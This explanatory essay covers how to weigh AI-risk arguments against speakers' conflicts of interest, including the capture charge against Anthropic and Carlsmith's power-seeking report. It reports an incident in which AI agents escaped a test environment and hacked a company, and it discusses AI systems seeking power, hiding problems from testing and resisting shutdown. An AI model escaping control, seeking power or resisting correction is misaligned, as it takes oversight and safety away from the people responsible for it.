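# Judging arguments about AI risk apart from the people who make them

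## When it matters who is making the argument

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of control, and how likely that is. The people and organisations arguing about this in public include AI companies, academics, charities, investors and journalists. Some think extinction is probable within decades, and others think the danger is imaginary. Many have money, careers or reputations at stake. Public beliefs about AI can win or lose a company customers, and critics have accused AI companies of warning about danger for profit. A safety researcher's salary may come from a donor who takes the danger seriously, and a sceptic who has spent ten years calling it science fiction would find it awkward to change position. Each of these parties has a conflict of interest,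 meaning a stake in what others believe that could bias what they say or show.

People on every side have such conflicts, so a listener who ignored everyone with a stake would have few people left to hear. How much the stake should count depends on whether the speaker is offering an argument or testimony. Anyone with the right knowledge can check an argument's premises and whether the conclusion follows from them, whoever wrote it. Testimony is a claim that listeners accept because of who says it, since they cannot check it themselves. An engineer who publishes the transcripts and code of an experiment in which an AI model deceived its testers offers an argument that the model can deceive. If the same engineer says only that what happens inside the laboratory is frightening, that is testimony, and its value depends on what the engineer knows, how honest they are and what they stand to gain.

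Public statements about AI usually mix argument with testimony. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may add fifty pages of reasoning, but the figure is still largely testimony, because readers can't reproduce the judgement that led from that reasoning to 30% rather than 10%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about how far readers should trust such judgements from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that the risk is very high. It argues that very high confidence in a "fast take-off", a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI, was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the people who expected one had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. The dispute over how far to trust him therefore depends partly on how good particular arguments were.

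### Accusations of bias

An ad hominem argument rejects a claim because of something about the person who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry describes an abusive version, such as rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her for hunting without a licence, and a *tu quoque* ("you too") version, such as ignoring a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does. The circumstantial version, in which a critic alleges that a position is based on self-interest and not evidence, comes up very often in arguments about AI. In the encyclopedia's example, industrialists produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound.

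The genetic fallacy is broader than the ad hominem. It treats the origin of a claim, whether a person, an institution or a tradition, as settling whether the claim is true. Lander University's logic teaching page, *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, groups the two together and gives both fallacious and non-fallacious uses of such arguments.

Philosophers have moved away from the older textbooks' view that ad hominem arguments are always fallacious. David Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that the textbooks call every personal attack irrelevant to the merits of the opponent's position, and he disputes that classification. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote books on individual fallacies, held that an ad hominem is sometimes legitimate. He saw fallacies of this sort as corruptions of good arguments, as Scientific American reported when his *Media Argumentation*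 came out.

Walton worked with argumentation schemes, which are patterns of everyday reasoning that come with a list of critical questions. In his scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that E is an expert in subject S and that E asserts *p* on the basis of knowledge of S, and the conclusion is *p*. The listener then asks whether E is in fact an expert in S and was speaking in a professional capacity. The listener may presume *p* only if both answers are yes, and later information can still overturn that presumption. An obvious question to add is whether E profits if people believe *p*. A yes would also remove the support that E's assertion gave *p*, leaving *p* as likely as it was before E spoke.

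Pointing out a speaker's bias is legitimate when the speaker is asking for trust. If a factory owner says the factory's emissions are legal but offers no evidence, the owner's motive is a good reason to withhold belief. If the owner hands over the instruments, the raw readings and the sampling schedule, an inspector can repeat the measurements and the motive stops mattering. The motive still matters if the owner hands over genuine readings but chooses which days to include, because the owner may have left out days when emissions were too high.

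Appeals to experts are also weaker when the experts disagree, a problem that applies with some force to AI risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is an error in such cases to rest one's view on only some of the authorities. It also doesn't follow that the truth lies halfway between them. The philosophers Akin and Casey, whose work the same entry covers, treat that inference as a separate fallacy and call it bothsiderism.

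### What an interested warning is worth

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who also appear in the encyclopedia's survey, measure an argument's strength by probability. Two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength, depending on what the listener already believed and how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from competing ones. Their approach lets us roughly quantify the effect of a conflict of interest.

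Take a listener who gives some danger a 20% probability. A speaker who benefits from alarm then issues a warning. Suppose this speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and with probability 0.8 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after the warning is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82, or about 22%.

The warning raises the listener's probability for the claim by two percentage points. Suppose instead that the warning comes from someone who loses by giving it, and who would give it with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. The results differ because of the ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is 1.125 for the first speaker and 6 for the second.

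| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's probability after a warning | Listener's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% | 16% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row is the one people most often get wrong. If a speaker would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence, and a listener who started at 20% should stay there. A listener who drops to 10% because the warning is obviously self-interested commits the genetic fallacy. The warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was not real.

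The silence column shows that if the speaker who gains by warning says nothing, the listener's probability falls by nearly half, because silence from that speaker is surprising. A listener learns far more when an interested party does something unexpected than when it does what its interests predict.

All this assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice estimating them is the hard part. A company that calls its own product dangerous may be inviting regulation, apparently against its interest, or advertising how powerful the product is. Counting speakers can also mislead. Ten warnings like the first one, from people who reached their views independently, would together have a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raise the listener's probability from 20% to 45%. Ten warnings from people who read the same essays and get money from the same funders might be hardly stronger evidence than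 one.

### Argument and authority

A listener can avoid these guesses about motive by looking at the reasons themselves. The standard statement of this idea in the AI risk debate is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by Yudkowsky, whose judgement the forum post examined. He imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, reasonably believes Barry's claim at 90% and Charles's at 10%. Both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and Barry now has at best a minor advantage. In a companion case, David supports a claim about physics with a detailed argument, while Ernie supports a different one with leaps of faith. David's claim remains far more plausible even after Arthur learns that the two have the same credentials. A speaker's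 authority therefore adds little once a listener knows the argument, although a listener who knows only the authority still needs to hear the argument.

The explanation is a fact about conditional probability. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and when it runs the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should give 9% to a slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning in addition that it is night changes nothing, since night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky draws the same sort of chain for opinion: the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and the arguments produce belief among experts. Expert belief is a sign of truth only by way of the arguments, so for a listener who has them,

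P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

A conflict of interest can change what an expert believes or says, but it doesn't affect the rocks, so knowing the full argument screens it off too.

The equation holds only if the listener has the whole argument and can follow it, and Yudkowsky concedes that this never fully happens. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and a listener who hears all the evidence a lesser authority considered still doesn't learn what that person missed. Some steps of an argument also rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky grants that a statement about probability theory deserves slightly more belief when it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist eminent in that field, than when it comes from Yudkowsky, though a stronger argument easily outweighs the difference.

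A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin wrote that full technical cases are put before an audience able to understand them in only a few rare areas, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people by default give authority too much credence when they could partly evaluate the arguments. A reader who joined the thread in 2024 thought the opposite error had since become common. In this reader's view, popular cranks are practised debaters, and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A partial check can easily miss a single flaw that invalidates an argument.

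Arguments about AI risk are hard to judge apart from the people who make them. A complete argument needs premises about how training shapes what a system pursues, how fast capabilities will grow, how companies and governments will behave, and whether safeguards will hold. Hardly anyone can check all of these. A reader who has verified some of them still relies on testimony for the rest, and on the advocate's good faith not to have left out anything relevant.

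### Selected evidence

An arguer can badly mislead listeners by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Suppose that each study of a claim independently comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If three studies are drawn at random and all are favourable, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4, which raises a listener's probability for the claim from 20% to 46%.

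Suppose that an advocate has ten such studies, picks out three favourable ones and does not mention the rest. The listener learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That would happen with probability 0.988 if the claim were true and 0.833 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the listener should raise their probability for the claim from 20% to 23%. If the advocate would have shown every favourable study, then three shown out of ten means that the other seven were unfavourable. The ratio falls to about 0.2, and the listener should end up near 5%.

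The same three papers can therefore support 46%, 23% or 5%, depending on how they reached the listener. Checking them line by line would not show which figure to adopt, since all three may be flawless. Knowing that the advocate has a conflict of interest helps, because it is a reason to ask how many studies there were. But friends who pass on the articles they find convincing will produce much the same selection without any malice.

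Medicine has the best data on how often something like this happens, because companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could say very little about them.

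The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies looked no worse than the others on how they randomised patients, followed them up or reported outcomes, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial unaware of who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on work by Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, listed ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the design, the selective reporting of good results and "spin" in the write-up. A trial can be well run and still favour the sponsor's drug because it was tested against a weak competitor.

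Some of the gap may not come from bias, because companies probably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that they already have reason to think will work. A comparison of published studies cannot fully separate the two effects. A ratio of 1.27 is a reason to give sponsored studies less weight, but not to ignore them. The figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* are more worrying. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, compared with 85 of the 106 with mixed funding. Trials with the full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor. These are the most cited trials, and successes may attract more citations, but if nine in ten results are favourable, one more favourable result adds little information.

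### Opposed advocates

Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing the other side. A second advocate who wants the opposite conclusion and has access to the same ten studies will produce the seven unfavourable ones, even if the listener didn't know they existed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when this works. They assumed that the parties can withhold information but that anything they show can be verified.

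A sufficiently shrewd listener may not need to hear from competing speakers. If the listener knows which facts a speaker could have shown and what the speaker wants, the listener can assume that anything left out is unfavourable to the speaker's case. An advocate with five favourable studies out of ten must then show all five, since the listener will count any missing one as unfavourable. A naive or ill-informed listener can't reason this way, and competition among interested parties is not generally enough to make up for it. The most important exception for public debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because competition can then reduce how much the listener has to know or suspect.

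Experiments suggest that listeners need help noticing what a speaker withholds. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants held private information that they could disclose to others or keep back. They disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise, and on average they correctly predicted what the receivers would do. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, which nobody gets on existential catastrophe.

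Later theory has strengthened the case for opposition but added conditions. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) modelled rivals who commission studies to persuade a listener, as lobbyists on both sides of a climate bill might, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. For nearly all such preferences, the listener learns the full truth. Either side could reveal everything, so neither will accept an outcome worse for it than full disclosure. Because gains and losses cancel, neither can do better than full disclosure either. Whenever something stays hidden, at least one side can gain by commissioning a more revealing study. The result fails if the rivals have only a very limited choice of studies, and opposition can then leave the listener less informed than no opposition would.

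Adding a speaker, even one with the opposite bias, can leave a listener worse off when speakers must spend time or money to prove what they know. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) explains why. A speaker with mildly favourable evidence expects another informed speaker to bring the listener closer to the truth on average, and so is tempted to keep quiet and save the expense. When hiding information is what costs money, each additional speaker instead makes the others more forthcoming. Honda faced such a penalty in 2015, when an American regulator fined it $70 million for failing to report death and injury claims.

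Disputes about AI risk only partly meet these conditions. The parties disagree largely about forecasts of unprecedented events, which no one can verify the way a court verifies a document. Careful rebuttals take weeks and are often unpaid. Two advocates who disagree about whether AI is dangerous may also share an interest in the public thinking it is important, in which case neither has a reason to present evidence that it isn't.

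Several groups have therefore tried to organise and fund the opposition. In a red-team review, the reviewers' task is to find flaws in an argument. In an adversarial collaboration, a method psychologists developed for their own disputes, opponents work together to agree on where they disagree and what evidence would shift each side's view. Argument mapping sets out an argument's premises in a diagram or structured list that shows how they support or undermine one another.

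Such projects often recruit both domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The organisers may ask them for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if AI systems are resisting shutdown by 2035 and at 1% if they are not, but one thinks such resistance is 60% likely and the other 2%. Their overall forecasts are about 30% and 2%, and they differ only because the two people disagree about how likely AI systems are to be resisting shutdown by then. A question is called a crux if its answer would change someone's view on the main question. These two people can investigate their crux without first deciding which of them has the worse motives.

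## The charge that AI companies warn of danger for profit

Since 2023, critics have accused the largest AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products to win favourable regulation, investment or attention. Some conclude that the danger isn't real, which is a circumstantial ad hominem. Others conclude only that nobody should take a company's word for it, which is reasonable. People often move from one conclusion to the other without noticing.

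### From the extinction statement to the White House

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. That October, Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research team Google Brain, accused the largest technology firms of spreading the "bad idea" of extinction by AI to bring about strict rules. He made the charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review, which Business Insider reported.

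Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "regulatory capture", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency regulating it, but in this dispute it means that a company frightens the government into passing rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun made a different complaint about the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

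Ng and LeCun each made two claims, one about why companies warn of extinction and one about whether extinction is a serious possibility. Evidence for the first does not support the second. Ng's phrase "bad idea" belongs to the second claim, which needs backing from facts about AI.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who then called the attack "perplexing".

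Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

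Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast with the investor Gavin Baker. Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei answered that the public had lost trust in the industry mainly for other reasons (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker and Sacks could both be right, but only if the warnings drove customers away from the industry while bringing Anthropic something worth more.

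### A leaked bill, a listing and a lawsuit

Two months later, a leak showed more clearly what Anthropic wanted from the government. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

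Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, went through the differences:

- Outside evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no set standards.
- The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
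- Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research, but thought that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed overall. The draft would also let a laboratory pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, and the Cochrane review of drug trials suggests that sponsorship can be associated with favourable findings even when a study passes the usual quality checks.

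Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Cimino described the draft as a translation of proposals Anthropic had already published. He said it left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law.

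The draft is a clear example of a conflict of interest, since Anthropic was writing rules that it would have to follow. It is good evidence of what the company wanted from Congress, but it doesn't show whether an AI model can help someone build a bioweapon.

Anthropic's stock market listing gave its leaders another stake in public opinion. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in a base offering that the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put at about $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei published an essay calling for federal regulation, and the shares rose sharply the same day (Nitzberg, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, 2026). One day's trading is poor evidence that the warning was profitable, because many things move a newly listed share. Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*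 (Fortune, 2026) reported that the price had already fallen below the offer price within a week of the listing.

The wording of the essay is stronger evidence for the charge than the share price. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wrote that the "best tools" for protection against careless or malicious AI can be other AI systems. Anthropic sells AI systems, so in this case the warning is also a reason to buy its product.

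American securities law also punishes companies that list their shares for hiding material risks from investors, so their lawyers tend to disclose every danger they can think of. An alarming passage in a share prospectus is therefore weak evidence, because the company would probably have included it anyway.

A week before the listing, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might one day destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze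 new models*, 2026).

The plaintiffs treat the executives' warnings as a damaging admission, while Sacks treats them as a sales pitch. Which reading is better depends on whether the executives expected to gain or lose by speaking, and they may well have expected both. The cyberattacks are a different kind of evidence, because investigators can examine server logs and interview the victims without judging Amodei's character.

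### Who gains from which answer

Many people who make the capture charge also have money at stake. Fortune (2023) described a group of venture capitalists who mocked AI regulation on stage, and said such investors had a vested interest in letting AI "run wild". Their position had some support in the Senate, which critics attributed to lobbying by the big technology companies. Sacks came to government from venture capital. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models for anyone to download, so a ban on open research would have directly hurt his employer. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported Ng's view that the threat was overblown and noted that he had cofounded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which teach people to use AI.

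Defenders of the companies have interests too. When Sacks attacked Anthropic, the investor Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman's firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic. Hoffman disclosed the investment himself.

Many researchers, charities and authors depend on other people taking AI risk seriously. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called them an "AI safety industrial complex". The phrase is rude, but they do have this interest. A charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose if everyone believed one was impossible. Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that the risk is high, published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he would find it hard to take that claim back. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the most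 widely read reports on the subject, worked for a grant-maker that funds AI safety and later for Anthropic. The nonprofits behind the November lawsuit get publicity from it, and Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) appeared on a website that asks for donations.

The sums are far larger on the industry's side, but their size is a poor guide to how much they bias someone. A researcher whose whole salary depends on one donor's views may feel more pressure than a billionaire with one AI investment among fifty.

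What people say also doesn't always match these interests. LeCun had accused Bengio of supplying the lobbyists with ammunition, but by October 2026 Bengio was urging people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was helping the companies with their marketing.

### What the capture theory predicts

The capture charge is a factual claim, so people can test it. If big technology companies in general profited from fear of extinction, their leaders should have spread it, but most did not. As of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of one of these companies to say outright that AI threatened humanity's existence, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed the idea. Anthropic was also the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, according to Nolan. This evidence counts against Ng's version of the charge, which was about the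 biggest companies as a group, but it counts less against Sacks's version, which is about Anthropic.

Sacks's version implies that Anthropic should favour rules that burden its smaller rivals. The SB 53 exemption, which anyone can check in the text of the law, is evidence against this, but it doesn't remove the advantage of size. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be about 1.7% of revenue for a challenger earning $600 million, but 0.14% for a company earning $7 billion, the annual rate Amodei gave for Anthropic in October 2025. A small startup would pay nothing, while a company just large enough to become a serious competitor would pay about twelve times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic. Kahn, who favours regulation, similarly conceded that restaurant chains probably find health rules easier to follow than family businesses do.

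The leaked bill fits the theory less well than it might seem. A company trying to regulate its rivals out of business would want expensive licensed audits and a regulator with the power to refuse approval. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer cheap and undemanding audits, and it made models very hard to block. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect the company from the government, which is how Hashim explained it.

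Critics have accused Anthropic of self-interest both for wanting rules that are too strict and for wanting rules that are too weak. Either accusation might be correct, but a critic who would have seen self-interest whatever the bill contained has learned nothing about Anthropic's motives from this one.

If Anthropic warns of danger for profit, the warnings should also make it money. Some benefits are easy to see, including press attention and customers who want protection from AI attacks, but there have been drawbacks too. Anthropic's support for state laws brought it into conflict with the White House, which was also a customer. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and in November the plaintiffs in San Francisco quoted industry leaders' warnings against them. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing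 to sell to companies under Chinese control, though he gave no figure. These drawbacks make a purely cynical explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a cynical company can misjudge a strategy's drawbacks.

The evidence probably supports the view that Anthropic's leaders believe much of what they say about danger and also choose policies and wording that suit the company. Outsiders can't measure precisely how much each motive contributes, but they can examine many of the company's claims without knowing this.

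### One warning taken apart

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wrote that such models had made the evidence of AI's power and risk "undeniable". He called for compulsory testing for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using fear as marketing.

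Amodei did not set out the cybersecurity part as a list of premises, but it needs roughly these six.

| Premise | Public evidence | What rests on the company's word | Outside check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mythos Preview exploits software flaws much better than earlier models. | Epoch AI found a real jump. | Unpublished test results | Run old and new models against the same targets |
| 2. It finds serious flaws that other methods miss. | Epoch AI found the practical gain unclear. | The number and severity of undisclosed flaws | Have software maintainers confirm each flaw, and have a second team search the same code with older tools |
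| 3. Attackers with such a model could seriously damage defended systems. | AI agents broke into a real company in July 2026. | Any private trials against defended networks | Stage attacks on a copy of a network with defenders at work |
| 4. Later models will be more dangerous. | Past trends in published test scores | The abilities of unreleased models | Give evaluators early access and the right to publish |
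| 5. Companies won't control the danger voluntarily. | A mixed record | Internal decisions about training and release | Audit those decisions, including the ones that went against safety staff |
| 6. Compulsory testing, with power to block a model, would do more good than harm. | The texts of proposed laws, and experience in other industries | Almost nothing | Have independent analysts estimate the costs and benefits |

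Epoch AI, a research group, examined the first two premises in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It judged the model to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This result, which a debate about Amodei's sincerity would not have revealed, supports part of Anthropic's warning and leaves another part open.

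Outsiders gained another way to check in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so a tester who sees it fail at a hacking task can't be sure which model failed. The release also bears on motive, because Anthropic was now selling a model similar to one it had treated as too dangerous for the public in April. The April warning may have been partly publicity, or the company may have spent the months in between building the safeguards.

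The July break-in is relevant to premises 3 and 5. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. The break-in is much better evidence than an executive's prediction, since it happened to another company and an outside investigator studied it, but it doesn't show what a criminal could do to a bank that was expecting an attack. As for premise 5, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview show that companies sometimes restrain themselves, though the break-in shows that their precautions can fail.

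Premise 4 depends most on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI can see models that the public can't, and each chooses which results to publish. Early access for evaluators would help only if they could also publish results that the company disliked.

Together, the six premises would support testing models for hacking ability, but they would not establish that AI might cause human extinction. That conclusion requires further premises about whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them. A reader who accepts the cybersecurity argument and then also accepts a company's extinction forecast is again relying on the company's word.

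Suppose a court case turned up emails in which Anthropic's executives agreed to overstate what Mythos Preview could do in order to raise the company's valuation. Readers should then disregard Anthropic's claims about unpublished tests and unreleased models, along with any published score that no outsider had reproduced. They should return to the probability that the remaining evidence supports, and go no lower. A flaw that a program's maintainers had confirmed and repaired would still have been real, and the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. Premise 6 would be unaffected, because the case for compulsory testing does not depend on Anthropic's honesty.

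Proof that Sacks was protecting his investments would have the same limited effect. In August he wrote that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Whatever his reasons, anyone can check that prediction against the number of frontier models that companies release each year and the time it takes to test one.

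## One risk report, twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out one of the best-known arguments that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity, and estimates the chance that they will do so by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety. He listed the argument's six premises and gave each a probability to make productive disagreement easier. Open Philanthropy then asked a varied group of people to review the report, and later paid for a panel of superforecasters to do the same.

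### Six premises and their product

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives may have a reason to take power and to stop people from correcting it. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

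These are the premises, with the probability he gave each in 2021:

1. Timelines (65%): by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives (80%): people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do but still look attractive to release.
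4. Large failures (65%): some systems in use will seek power in ways nobody intended, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is Carlsmith's estimate for a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that every premise is true:

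0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Humanity could survive such a catastrophe but, for example, lose all say in its own future.

Carlsmith gave his lowest figures to alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets. They also have reasons not to release a system they distrust, and he expected testing to expose many problems unless the system managed to hide them. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might regain control after a disaster of that size, although he thought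 the outlook by then would be "dire".

He did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, but doubling his figure for the disempowerment premise from 40% to 80% would alone produce that rise.

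These numbers are still testimony, but a reader who distrusts the 40% for alignment difficulty can replace it and keep the rest of the argument. A sceptical reader given only a forecast of 5% has to accept or reject it.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

The reviewers filled in a questionnaire about whether the argument was clear and convincing, and most gave their own probability for each premise. They sent their answers to Open Philanthropy, which by default passed them on to Carlsmith. Carlsmith's online collection (2021) now has twelve reviews, two of them anonymous, and some of his replies. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it published.

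The twelve overall estimates range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to above 77%. The median is a little under 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, but it summarizes such a divided group poorly. David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, gave the lowest estimate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave the highest.

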